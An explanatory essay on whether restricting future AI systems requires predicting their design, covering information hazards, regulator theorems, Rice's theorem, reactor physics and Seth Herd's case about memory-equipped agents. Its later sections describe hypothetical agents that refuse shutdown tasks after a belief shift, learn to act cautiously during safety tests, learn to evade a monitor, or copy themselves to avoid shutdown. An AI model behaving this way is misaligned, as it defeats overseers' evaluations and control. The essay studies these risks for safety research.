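# Whether restricting future AI systems requires understanding how they will work

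## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems restrict them by training them to refuse certain requests, filtering their output, or cutting them off from parts of a computer network. Engineers design nearly all of these measures for systems that already exist. Researchers in AI safety want measures ready for systems that do not exist yet, above all for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. They disagree about whether anyone can prepare such measures without first predicting how the future systems will work. They also disagree about whether to publish such predictions, since a good description of how a powerful system will work may help somebody build it.

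Suppose a researcher facing this dilemma thinks that combining existing techniques in a particular way would produce AGI within three to five years, or sooner if a company made a serious effort. She may well be wrong. But she believes that if she is right, safety researchers could start at once on restrictions for this design, which would be much easier than preparing for a machine nobody can picture. Any laboratory that wants to build AGI first could also use her idea.

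She could work out the restrictions alone, which would keep the idea from people who would try to build the system. But then nobody would check her reasoning, and she might spend years on a design that would never have worked. Other safety researchers might also go on preparing for the wrong kind of system. Publishing would bring her critics and helpers, but it would also give the idea to builders. She could also show it to a few trusted colleagues and hope they keep it to themselves.

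### What must be known and what may be said

Her case contains two questions. The knowledge question is what a person must know about a future AI system in order to restrict it, which is mostly a matter of engineering, with some law. The disclosure question is whom she should tell what she knows, which depends on who would hear it and what they would do with it. People arguing about AGI designs often switch from one question to the other. For example, one person claims that safety work requires a description of the future system, and another replies that producing the description will make the system arrive sooner. The reply may be true, but it doesn't refute the claim.

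All four combinations of answers are coherent. For example, the researcher may think that good restrictions depend on the details of the design, and that the benefit of bringing more people to the problem by publishing outweighs the help she gives to developers. Kaj Sotala (2025) made a similar choice about disclosure in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, which lists simple tasks at which large language models (LLMs, the text-producing networks behind today's chatbots) failed. He published the list although he expected that the major laboratories might fix those failures as soon as they read about them.

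She may instead think that safety researchers must know the design but should study it only in private. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, comes close to this view. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he says he believes language models will plateau before they transform the world, but he declines to argue for this, partly because he finds it hard to discuss in public without spreading dangerous information.

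She may instead think that nobody needs to know the design, because restrictions can apply to what a system is able to do, regardless of how it works. Publishing would then do little harm if she expects developers with far more staff to find the same idea within months. But if she thinks they might miss it, her prediction adds nothing to safety and any help it gives them is harmful, so she should drop the subject. Whether restrictions require knowing the design therefore affects how much is lost by staying silent, but it doesn't settle whether she should publish.

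Neither question has a simple yes-or-no answer, because "knowing" and "telling" can each mean different things. Knowing about a future system might mean knowing that it will be able to write software unaided, or having its detailed design. Telling might mean informing one trusted reader or publishing to the whole internet. Much of the disagreement depends on these differences, so they need clearly defined terms.

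### One agent under four descriptions

A *language-model agent* is a language model together with the tools, memory and control program that let it carry out tasks over many steps. Claude Code, a programming assistant from Anthropic, is an example. Its language model is a network of numerical weights that Anthropic first trained to predict text and then trained further to follow instructions. On its own, the model only produces text. A control program passes the user's request to the model, reads the reply, carries out any command in it (such as opening a file or running a test) and feeds the result back, repeating this until the work is finished or the user steps in. The assistant also keeps a to-do list and can read notes from earlier sessions in a text file.

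The agent's *capability level* is what it can do, regardless of what it consists of. "It can find and repair a fault in a large program that it has never seen before" is a statement about capability level, and a tester can check it without looking inside the agent. The result can depend on how the tester asks, though. Sotala gave several early-2025 models a sliding puzzle with six pieces on a board of nine squares, and asked for the smallest number of moves from one arrangement to another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves, and pieces vanished from its diagrams and later reappeared. Four models from other companies each made at least one illegal diagonal move. Sotala then asked Claude how to solve such a puzzle in general before giving it the two arrangements. This time it wrote and ran a short program, which found the correct solution of 15 moves. A reader later reported that o3, a newer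 model from OpenAI, solved the puzzle from the original request by writing its own search program. A measured capability level is therefore specific to the date of the test and the way the tester asked.

A system's *technical form* consists of its parts, how its developers train it, what memory it has, and the medium in which it reasons. In Claude Code, the parts are a language model and a control program, the notes are plain text, and the model does much of its reasoning in a *chain of thought*, the words it writes out before it answers or acts. One can imagine a rival agent that repairs the same faults at the same speed but stores what it learns by altering its own weights, and reasons in long strings of numbers that no person can read. The two would have the same capability level but different technical forms. An inspector who relied on reading the notes would find none in the rival agent,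 though a customer might never notice the difference.

The *mechanism* is the internal computation by which a system produces its behaviour, and it is easy to confuse with technical form. Anthropic's engineers know the form of Claude Code as well as anyone can, since they wrote the control program and hold every weight of the model. That alone does not tell them why a model that can describe the right method for a puzzle fails to use it when given the puzzle. Sotala guesses that the models reach for a stock pattern that resembles the problem and apply it without checking that it fits. This is a hypothesis about mechanism, and a complete description of the system's form would neither confirm nor refute it. So a researcher who correctly predicts the technical form of the first AGI may still be ignorant of much that determines its behaviour.

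A *restriction*, finally, is anything meant to keep an AI system's behaviour within bounds, including choices about how the system is made. For the programming agent, restrictions include training the model to refuse to write a computer virus, having a second model review each command before the control program runs it, and denying the agent access to the internet. A law that requires the developer to test the agent before release is also a restriction. Some restrictions depend heavily on the system's technical form. Reviewing commands works because the agent acts through separate, readable commands that the control program can hold back. If an agent steered a machine directly through a continuous signal, there would be no separate commands to hold back. A law, by contrast, could specify a capability level without mentioning any component of the system.

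### Research that serves two ends, and information that does harm

*Safety research* is work meant to make AI systems behave as intended or to limit the harm they do. *Alignment* is the part of safety research concerned with a system's goals. *Capabilities research* is work meant to make AI systems able to do more. These definitions classify research by its purpose, but the results can be used for other purposes. A study of how an agent's goals might drift once it has a lasting memory is safety research, but it can also remind a developer that agents lack a lasting memory and would be more useful with one.

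Seth Herd, a safety researcher who came to the field from computational neuroscience, ran into this problem. In a comment under Sotala's post, he recalled writing in 2023 about adding memory and similar faculties to language models, and being unsure how hard to press the point because he feared speeding up capabilities work. By 2025, he observed, many developers were openly working on memory, and OpenAI had announced memory across all of a user's ChatGPT conversations a few days after he published a later piece on the subject. Developers evidently reached the idea despite his caution. Nobody can tell from this one case whether they would have reached it sooner if he had pressed harder.

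What worried him is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an *information hazard*. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) defines this as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sorts such hazards partly by how the information travels, and three of his classes fit the researcher's case closely. If she released working code or a complete training recipe, that would be a data hazard, like the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. If she released only the outline of the design, that would be an idea hazard. The idea of using fission to make a bomb, for example, may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, since he can work out the details himself. An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already in print, because pointing to one especially potent possibility saves others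 a long search. Since her design consists of existing techniques, this last class may apply to her most directly, and the fact that the techniques are already published does not rule it out. Silence is not automatically safe either. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who discovers the attempt may infer that the secret is valuable.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so an AGI design that would not work does not qualify. The researcher does not know at the outset whether her design would work, and the checking she needs to do for safety is also what would turn a guess into something dangerous. Bostrom expressly leaves aside how the harms of information compare with its benefits. A fact can therefore be an information hazard and still be well worth publishing, and calling a prediction an information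 hazard raises the question of whether to disclose it without settling it.

On internet forums, "infohazard" also came to mean information that hurts the person who learns it. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) wanted to keep the word for that meaning alone, with the spoiler for a half-read novel as his standard example. His example of the more common case, collectively destructive information, was a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing it wouldn't hurt the average person and might even benefit them, but society would much rather nobody knew it than everybody did. Yudkowsky considered "sociohazard" and a reader's suggestion of "outfohazard" before choosing *exfohazard* for information that is harmless to the person who holds it but harmful if others learn it. One commenter saw no reason to take "infohazard"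 away from people in biodefence, who already used it in Bostrom's broad sense.

"Exfohazard" is narrower than Bostrom's term and carries a stronger claim. Yudkowsky had in mind information whose spread does more harm than good to everyone else taken together. A commenter under *Publishing alignment research and infohazards*, another forum post, shortened this to information that should not be leaked. Someone who calls a predicted AGI design an exfohazard is therefore already claiming that it should not be disclosed, and needs to support that claim with an argument.

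### Who holds what

Herd argues that safety researchers need to predict the technical form of the first AI able to take control from people, in enough detail to foresee how attempts to align it are likely to fail, and he publishes his own predictions. Byrnes works from a different technical prediction and studies the dangers of AI built on the principles of the brain.

Tamsin Leake, who founded the alignment research group Orthogonal, is the clearest advocate of withholding. She holds that people who care about safety should not publicly discuss what would make AI systems more capable, and she applies this rule to predictions about design. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, went further in one respect and began keeping most of its new results private unless it decided to release them.

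Leake and Herd disagree less than it may appear. She could accept everything he claims about the need for predictions and still ask him to make them privately. Leake disagrees more directly with Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, who holds that sharing information about what language models and language-model agents can do is on balance good for safety. Even they disagree only in part, since describing what existing agents can do is different from disclosing an unpublished design for a better one, and a person could consistently want to publish the description but keep the design private.

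## Must a regulator have a model of what it regulates?

People who claim that nobody can restrict a system without understanding it can cite some mathematics. Since the nineteenth century, engineers and mathematicians have studied *regulators*, meaning anything that keeps a quantity within bounds despite disturbances. Thermostats and autopilots are regulators. So is a restriction on an AI system, where the disturbances are what users ask for and what the system tries. Several theorems state what a successful regulator must have, and the best known is summarized by the slogan that a good regulator must be a model of whatever it regulates. If the slogan were right, and "model" meant what safety researchers mean by understanding, restricting an AI system would require understanding it.

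### Counting responses

The simplest of these results is the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). It concerns how many different responses a regulator can make. Suppose six disturbances can affect a machine, and its regulator can only set a lever to the left, middle or right. The letters a to f stand for six outcomes.

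| Disturbance | Lever left | Lever middle | Lever right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d | c |
| 2 | c | a | d |
| 3 | d | c | a |
| 4 | b | f | e |
| 5 | e | b | f |
| 6 | f | e | b |

No column contains the same letter twice, so no setting of the lever turns two disturbances into the same outcome. The regulator can get outcome a after disturbances 1, 2 and 3 by choosing left, middle and right. Since a appears only once in each column, disturbances 4, 5 and 6 must then lead to something else. The regulator has to accept at least one more outcome, and b is enough because it can get b after all three. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes, which here is 6/3 = 2. Ashby also wrote the law with logarithms, so that the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. Here that is log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1 bit, the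 variety of two outcomes.

Ashby pointed out that no invention could overturn the law of requisite variety, because it is a fact about how one can arrange letters in a table. For the same reason, Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law a limited tautology and warned that designers who treat it as a general truth may miss some of their options.

One such option matters a good deal for AI: a fourth response that cuts the power and stops the machine whatever the disturbance. Its column contains the same outcome six times, so the condition behind the law fails and this one response handles all six disturbances. Ashby allowed for such cases, noting that a regulator facing repeated outcomes need not adapt its move to every disturbance. If each outcome occurs k times in a column, the minimum variety falls by a further log k. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online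 summary, treats passive buffering the same way. For example, thick insulation reduces the number of disturbances a heating system has to respond to.

The law also requires rather little knowledge. With the original table, the regulator must recognise each disturbance and know which setting counters it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* makes this a separate requirement, which in the simplest case is a list pairing each disturbance with an action, as a thermostat pairs "too cold" with "heat". Someone could compile the list by trial and error without learning why the actions work, but they would have to meet or foresee every disturbance on it. For an AI system that nobody has built yet, most of the entries are unknown.

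### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove the much stronger claim that a good regulator must model the system it regulates. They wanted to show, for example, that the designer of an airport's traffic control has no alternative to modelling the flow of aircraft, even if someone might call this a waste of time.

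Conant and Ashby's theorem involves the states a system can be in, the regulator's possible responses, and the outcomes. The state and the response together determine the outcome. Each state occurs with a fixed probability, and the regulator chooses each response with a probability that can depend on the state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the *entropy* of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how scattered the outcomes are. It is zero if the same thing always happens, and one bit if there are two equally likely outcomes. It doesn't measure whether outcomes are good, so a regulator that always produces the same bad outcome counts as optimal. To shorten the proof, they also assume that all optimal regulators produce the same probability distribution over outcomes.

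The main step shows that all the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state lead to the same outcome. Suppose one outcome happens 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. In a state that comes up a fifth of the time, the regulator tosses a fair coin to choose between a response leading to the common outcome and one leading to the rare outcome, so this state contributes ten percentage points to each. If the regulator always chose the first response in that state, the split would become 80 to 20 and the entropy of the outcomes would fall from 0.88 bits to 0.72, so the coin-tossing regulator was not optimal.

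An optimal regulator may still alternate between responses that lead to the same outcome, but it gains nothing by doing so. The simplest optimal regulator picks one response for each state, so its behaviour is a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby mean only this function when they speak of a model. They concede that some optimal regulators, all needlessly complicated, are not models of the system, but they still conclude that the theorem makes modelling compulsory rather than optional.

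The claim that every regulator needs a model is still repeated without its original qualification. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) relies on the good regulator theorem to claim that whoever makes the decisions in a controlled system must have a good model of the environment. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that computation could produce consciousness, also accepts that every regulator needs a model, but it counts a thermostat as containing a model of room temperature, which would make the requirement very easy to meet.

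### How much of a model?

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, called the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. Under that paper's definition, a regulator counts as a model if it merely copies the system's state as its output, however complex the system is, or even if it does the same thing in every state. Wentworth also noted that the proof assumes the regulator has access to the system's true state, while a real regulator must infer the state from instrument readings. A commenter on Wentworth's post quoted the mathematician John Baez, who got stuck on the original paper's notation and gave up looking for a clear statement of its hypotheses.

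The proof becomes valid if we assume that the readings determine the state. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves exactly like one that first reconstructs the state and then acts on it. But a regulator can behave this way without reconstructing anything, for example by looking up each reading in a printed list of responses.

Wentworth went on to find conditions under which a regulator must hold a model. Suppose a doctor examines a patient in the morning and leaves a note for a colleague on the night shift, who will have only the note and the evening's events to go by. If the colleague only has to decide whether to give a painkiller, one line is enough. But the evening might bring such a wide range of possible decisions that any two different assessments of the patient would call for different treatment in at least one of them. The shortest note that always allows the best decision must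 then record exactly how probable each diagnosis is on the morning's evidence, which most people would call a model. Wentworth's result requires that the decisions be optimal, that information arrive in stages, that the regulator store as little as possible, and that later events pose a rich enough range of problems. A filter that only has to block instructions for making nerve gas faces one problem, and it doesn't have to be optimal or minimise storage.

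Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, defend the slogan in a different way. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable situations that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can use this set to attribute beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in a given internal state, the observer says it believes the environment is in one of the states that the set pairs with that internal state. They prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and senses, so an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model.

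Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to show how little having a model may involve. It has only one internal state, so under their theorem it has only one belief, that things are as they should be and will stay that way. A detective eliminating suspects also has a model under the theorem, but hers changes with every clue. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the advice that designers should always begin by building a model. The philosopher Imran Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, thinks such definitions are too broad to show that models are necessary at all. He would require a model to make predictions that represent particular features of the world and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

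### Copying the disturbance

Thobani's title refers to the *internal model principle*, a theorem from control engineering that Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published in 1976. The theorem concerns a plant (the thing under control, such as a car), a controller, and an outside source of disturbances. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), a controller that cancels a whole class of disturbances exactly, and continues to do so when the plant differs slightly from its description, must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances.

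A car's cruise control shows what such a copy looks like. Suppose it is set to 100 km/h and the car reaches a long hill of constant slope. A controller that opens the throttle in proportion to the missing speed will settle somewhat below 100, because it holds the throttle further open only while some speed is missing. A better controller adds up the error over time, so the throttle setting u changes at the rate du/dt = k × e, where e is the missing speed and k is a constant. Once the car settles, u stops changing, so e must be zero. The controller's entire internal model is its ability to hold a constant throttle setting when there is no error, which copies the constancy of the slope. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) describes this method, integral control, as the clearest success of regulation theory.

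More complicated disturbances require a more complex controller. To cancel a regular wave, the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency. *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* (2026) considers disturbances that follow a polynomial in time. The controller then needs a separate copy of the system that generates the disturbance for each error it must remove. A polynomial of degree N requires N + 1 stored numbers, so a road that steepens at a constant rate would require two.

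The cruise control models the hill but contains no copy of the car. Its designer must know enough about the car to stop the speed from swinging ever more widely, but the principle does not require a full description of the system being controlled. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Manuel Baltieri and colleagues add that the "model" in some versions of the theorem is a relation between two descriptions the designer uses, and need not correspond to any component inside the controller. They also note that many control strategies violate one of the assumptions the paper needs.

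In a newer theorem, "model" has a stronger meaning. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals, including goals that take several steps, must have learned to predict its environment. One can extract these predictions from the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in pursuit of each goal, and so estimate how likely each action is to lead to each result. The estimate improves as the agent performs better or pursues more complex goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that are less general, that cannot see their whole environment, or that choose partly at random, although the estimate is poorer for the last group.

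Suppose a safety team is the agent in this theorem and an AI system is its environment. If the team can reliably steer the system towards any of a wide range of ends, it must be able to predict how the system will respond to the team's actions. This demanding requirement may well be the relevant one for someone who hopes to direct an AGI's work in detail. But the theorem does not apply to a team that only wants to keep the system off the internet, because that team has a single goal.

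Even where a regulator needs a real model, the model only has to capture which responses follow which inputs. It need not include the system's technical form or mechanism, and a team that could predict every response might not know whether the system was a neural network. The designers need not have the model in their own heads either. Conant and Ashby remark that a model may simply develop as people improve a regulator, so a filter that developers train on thousands of examples may come to contain an excellent model that none of them can read. Testers can learn an existing system's responses by experiment, but they must infer a future system's responses from something else. Its technical form might be one basis for that inference, but none of these theorems shows that it is the only possible one.

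### Programs that nobody can check, and programs that anybody can stop

An impossibility result in computer science bears more directly on form. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can examine an arbitrary program and decide whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The result covers only properties of what a program computes, so a procedure can still check whether a program's text contains a particular letter.

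The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program ever issues a delete command. To find out whether a program P halts, someone could write a new program that runs P, discards its output, and issues a delete command once P has finished. The new program issues the command only if P halts, so the checker's result for the new program would also settle whether P halts. The same method would work for every other program, which Turing had shown is impossible, so the checker cannot exist. Rice showed that the same argument applies to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour.

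The theorem rules out any single procedure that works for all programs. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, or decide the question for every program of some restricted form. If a programming language cannot repeat an instruction, each program in it must finish within as many steps as it has instructions, so a checker can follow every path to the end. The Linux operating system uses a version of this idea. It lets users load small programs, in a format called eBPF, into its core only after a checker has confirmed that they will finish and will stay within the memory they may use. The checker rejects any program it cannot follow, including some harmless ones.

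Someone who wants a proof about an AI system's behaviour therefore has good reason to care about its technical form. But the Linux developers chose the form themselves and rejected programs that didn't fit it, without predicting what people would write. A laboratory could do the same with its own systems if it were willing to give up designs that its checker couldn't handle, although this wouldn't stop a rival from building them.

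The form of a system also affects why it is hard to check. Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to a language model producing a single word, because the network performs a fixed number of operations on a text of limited length. In principle, one could settle any question about the model by trying every input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of just ten fragments, far too many to check. A language-model agent that has a lasting memory and can write and run its own programs is much closer to the arbitrary programs the theorem covers.

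Rice's theorem limits what people can find out about a program as it stands, but they can still shut it down or change the conditions under which it runs. If an operating system stops every program after ten seconds, no program runs for longer than that, including programs nobody has read. Limits on computing power or network access can work in the same way. These measures still depend on keeping the off switch out of the system's reach and on somebody using it in time. A sufficiently capable system might first copy itself elsewhere or persuade its operator not to shut it down. Judging that danger mainly requires knowing the system's capability level, meaning what it can do and how fast.

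### Steam engines and reactors

People restrained early steam engines without being able to explain them. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712. In 1788 James Watt adopted the centrifugal governor, in which two heavy balls swing outwards as the engine speeds up and, through a linkage, partly close the steam valve. Watt had to know very little more than that more steam meant more speed. Sadi Carnot did not publish the first general theory of heat engines until 1824, and the laws of thermodynamics took shape around 1850.

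The governor acts only after the speed has changed. Conant and Ashby call this kind of regulation primitive because the error has to occur before the regulator can respond. They prefer regulators that detect the cause in advance, as a cow's skin detects cold air before her blood cools. The delay was tolerable in a mill, though some governors made the engine repeatedly speed up and slow down, and James Clerk Maxwell did not work out the conditions for avoiding this until 1868. Boilers were more dangerous. They burst throughout the nineteenth century, and the explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* in 1865 killed more than a thousand people. Engineers fitted safety valves, which release steam above a set pressure whatever the cause, and learned from the wrecks. They were able to learn this way because no single explosion ended the use of steam power or killed everyone who used it.

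The forum post *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position* argues that alignment research depends on knowing how AGI works. One commenter maintained that nobody could understand an engine without opening it and filling it with thermometers and pressure sensors, and that the same goes for AI. Another replied that nineteenth-century engineers had built good engines without internal sensors, but that they had a general theory, thermodynamics, and that AI needs one too. The dates fit a more modest claim, that theory helps improve engines but isn't needed to build working ones. Thermodynamics came a century after the first engines, and Carnot was trying to explain and improve machines that already worked.

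The builders of the first nuclear reactors might have caused a serious accident if they had worked this way. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which may split further nuclei. Engineers write k for the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. At k = 1 the power is steady, and at k = 1.001 every generation is 0.1 per cent larger than the last. Operators adjust k by moving control rods, which absorb neutrons.

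How fast the power grows depends on the length of a neutron generation. In a water-cooled reactor, a prompt neutron, one that comes straight from a splitting nucleus, lasts roughly 0.0001 seconds. If all neutrons were prompt, then at k = 1.001 the power would grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 0.0001 / 0.001 = 0.1 seconds. It would double in 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07 seconds, and grow about 22,000-fold in one second, too fast for any operator to control with rods.

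In fact about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 arrive late. They come from fragments of the split nuclei, after an average delay of around 12.5 seconds, which corresponds to a decay rate of 0.08 per second. At k = 1.001 the prompt neutrons cannot keep the reaction going by themselves, since 1.001 × 0.9935 is less than one, and so the growth has to wait for the late ones. After a small initial jump, the time the power takes to grow by a factor of e is approximately

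(0.0065 − 0.001) / (0.08 × 0.001) ≈ 69 seconds,

which means a doubling about every 48 seconds. This formula gives every late neutron the same average delay. The standard calculation sorts them into six groups with different delays and yields 38 seconds. The table repeats that calculation for larger values of k, leaving out the effects of heating, which slow the reaction in most power reactors.

| Excess of k over 1 | Doubling time if all neutrons were prompt | Doubling time with the late neutrons |
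|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07 s | 38 s |
| 0.5% | 0.014 s | 0.9 s |
| 0.8% | 0.009 s | 0.04 s |

Between the last two rows, the excess passes 0.65 per cent, and the prompt neutrons can sustain the growth alone. An engineer who knew the reactor only from cautious experiments with small excesses would have a long record of gentle behaviour and little evidence of where it stopped. He would have to cross the threshold to find it by experiment. Physicists could calculate the threshold before Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, because they had discovered the late neutrons in 1939.

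Even a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown depended to some extent on knowing how the chain reaction behaves. Dropping all the control rods will stop the reaction whatever started it. But a rod takes a second or more to fall, and that would often be too long without delayed neutrons, which slow the reaction's growth. Designers of an off-switch can be ignorant of much about the machine, but they must know how much time they will have to stop it.

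### Three senses of "necessary"

A steam engineer and a reactor physicist could disagree about whether theory was necessary for controlling their machines and both be right, because "necessary" has at least three senses. Knowledge is *necessary for a guarantee* if nobody could prove without it that a system will stay within bounds. The Linux checker needs its programs to have a known form to give its guarantee, while a time limit gives a much cruder guarantee without that knowledge. Knowledge is *necessary for good odds* if every restriction people could design without it would fail more often than they can accept. It is *merely helpful* if people could restrict the system well enough without it, but it makes their restrictions cheaper or more reliable, as Maxwell's analysis did for governors.

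Whether knowing a system's form is necessary for good odds of restricting it, or merely helpful, depends partly on how much failure people will accept. Suppose the best restriction designers can devise fails in one case out of ten if they don't know the form, and in one out of a hundred if they do. A company might accept the higher rate in a chatbot that recommends films, so the knowledge would be merely helpful. If the system's first failure could be irreversible, hardly anyone would accept one in ten, and the knowledge would be necessary. Two people can therefore agree on every engineering fact and still disagree about whether safety researchers need to know the form, because they accept different failure rates.

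Rice's theorem applies only to guarantees. Safety researchers who say they must predict the technical form of AGI are mostly talking about probabilities, and no theorem gives the two failure rates.

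## The argument for predicting the technical form of future AI

Herd's answer is that safety researchers who prepare without predicting the technical form will fail too often, and that they can predict enough of it to do better. In June 2026, after about three years of full-time work on alignment, Herd published a summary of his research that makes this case. He concentrates on the first AI system able to take control from people, because he doubts that people will get many tries at aligning it. His argument has four premises:

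1. The systems that most need restricting will differ from today's in technical form.
2. The differences will make restrictions fail in ways that today's systems don't show.
3. Researchers can foresee some of the differences, in enough detail to work out the likely failures.
4. Time and effort for safety work will be short, so preparing for the likely failures will achieve more than preparing for every conceivable one.

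If all four are true, some researchers should predict the design now and look for ways in which attempts to restrict it would go wrong.

Herd expects developers to start from a language model and add mental faculties that people have and language models mostly lack. A lasting memory would let the system learn from its work. *Metacognition*, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, would let it notice when it is unsure or has made a mistake. Better *executive function* would let it plan and stay on task. He thinks developers will align this system much as they align today's models, by training it on human ratings and written principles. He expects a few additions, such as a second copy of the model that reviews each plan before the system acts. His second premise is that the same methods will have different results in a system with these new faculties. For example, a model that learned to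 be honest within one conversation might not stay honest over six months of work.

The fourth premise depends on how hard alignment is. Forecasts won't help if alignment is easy enough for developers to manage without them, or if it is hopeless even with a head start. Herd thinks the difficulty lies somewhere in between, where a little advance work by outsiders could determine whether alignment succeeds. He puts humanity's chance of long-term survival at around 50 per cent.

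### Between today's models and ideal agents

Herd thinks most alignment research rests on one of two assumptions, though he grants that few researchers hold strictly to either. Prosaic alignment researchers, who experiment on current models, assume that the AI they will eventually have to align will resemble those models. Agent foundations researchers, who develop theories about idealised agents, assume nobody knows what the AI will look like, so they must solve the problem for every possible form. Herd offers predicting the AI's form as a neglected third option.

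The three approaches would treat memory differently. An experimenter might test whether a current model refuses to write a computer virus. A theorist might start from the argument, which Herd repeats in *The alignment stability problem*, that a sufficiently intelligent agent will try to protect its goals from change. Herd considers a language model with several loosely worded goals and a notebook. Its understanding of those goals could change long before it was able to protect them. He looked for theoretical work on how such a mixture of goals would stabilize and found very little.

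Herd's account of the other two groups is a bit unfair. A researcher may experiment on current models because no others exist yet, and still expect later ones to differ. A theorist may want results that hold whatever people build. But somebody still has to check whether a finding about today's models will hold for a system with a memory, and Herd is right that neither approach requires anyone to do so.

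### An agent that learns on the job

Herd develops his main example in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), which starts with an office worker who cannot form new memories. She could follow written instructions, but every unusual case would be new to her each time it came up, and her employer would have to keep adding to the instructions. An agent without memory has the same problem. It also costs more to run, because the company pays for the computing each time the agent works out the same solution.

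Developers therefore have a strong reason to let agents learn from their work, and at least three ways to do it. The agent can keep a running summary of its task in the text the model reads. It can store notes in a database and look up the relevant ones later. Developers can also adjust the model's weights through further training, known as *fine-tuning*.

Suppose a company trains an agent to be helpful, honest and harmless towards people. Before release, testers ask it a thousand times to shut down other AI agents that are wasting computing power, and it does so every time. After release, it begins to take notes. Most are routine, like Herd's example of a note recording the folder where a certain kind of report belongs. But after some months alongside other agents, it concludes that language-model agents are a type of person, and it stores this belief too. The next time someone asks it to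 shut down another agent, it may refuse because it was trained not to harm people. Nobody has attacked the agent or rewritten its goals. The testers' results are still accurate for the agent they tested, which had no stored notes.

The company would like to block such notes and keep the useful ones, but Herd doubts that anyone can separate them neatly. A filter could catch a note telling the agent to ignore its developers, but the harmful note in this case is a general statement about the world that doesn't mention the agent's goals. People change in a similar way. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian even though she dislikes cruelty no more than before.

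Learning can also weaken a restriction without the agent reaching any conclusion about its goals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical programming assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malicious software. After release, some users object to its refusals and explain, often truthfully, that they are security professionals. CodeBot learns that giving way usually satisfies the user, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. It might also learn to recognise safety tests by their formal style and behave more cautiously during them, in which case repeating the test would not reveal the change.

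The Initiative uses *continual learning* only for changes to the weights, while Herd and his collaborators also count lasting notes. The distinction matters for designing restrictions because an inspector who finds a harmful note can delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

Experiments support the claim about weights. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can erode a model's safe behaviour even when the new data are harmless. It compares this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that some training examples do much more damage than others. The most damaging examples were those with the strongest effect on the weights, while the model could learn its new task from examples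 with a moderate effect with little loss of alignment.

There is much less evidence that an agent's goals will shift because its beliefs do. Herd mentions reports of ChatGPT conversations in which the model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, but he had not tried to reproduce them. He suggests giving existing agents a memory and watching their beliefs develop in text-based simulated worlds, which researchers could do before agents become very competent. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* warns that an AI that is aligned at first, or that only occasionally plots against its developers, could start plotting consistently through updates to its long-term memory, and it proposes defences.

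### What the prediction adds

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), which Herd wrote with collaborators, asks which present restrictions depend on a model that stays fixed. At the moment, safety measures come last, because nothing changes the model after its developers have trained and tested it. Several measures lose much of their value without that advantage:

- Testers would find it hard to recreate months of connected memories in a laboratory, so tests before release would reveal less about the agent people actually use.
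- Developers sometimes leave dangerous material out of the training data, but an agent could learn it after release. An attacker could also supply it in pieces too small to look suspicious.
- If a second AI monitors the agent, and the agent sees which of its actions the monitor rejects, it could learn to get past the monitor.

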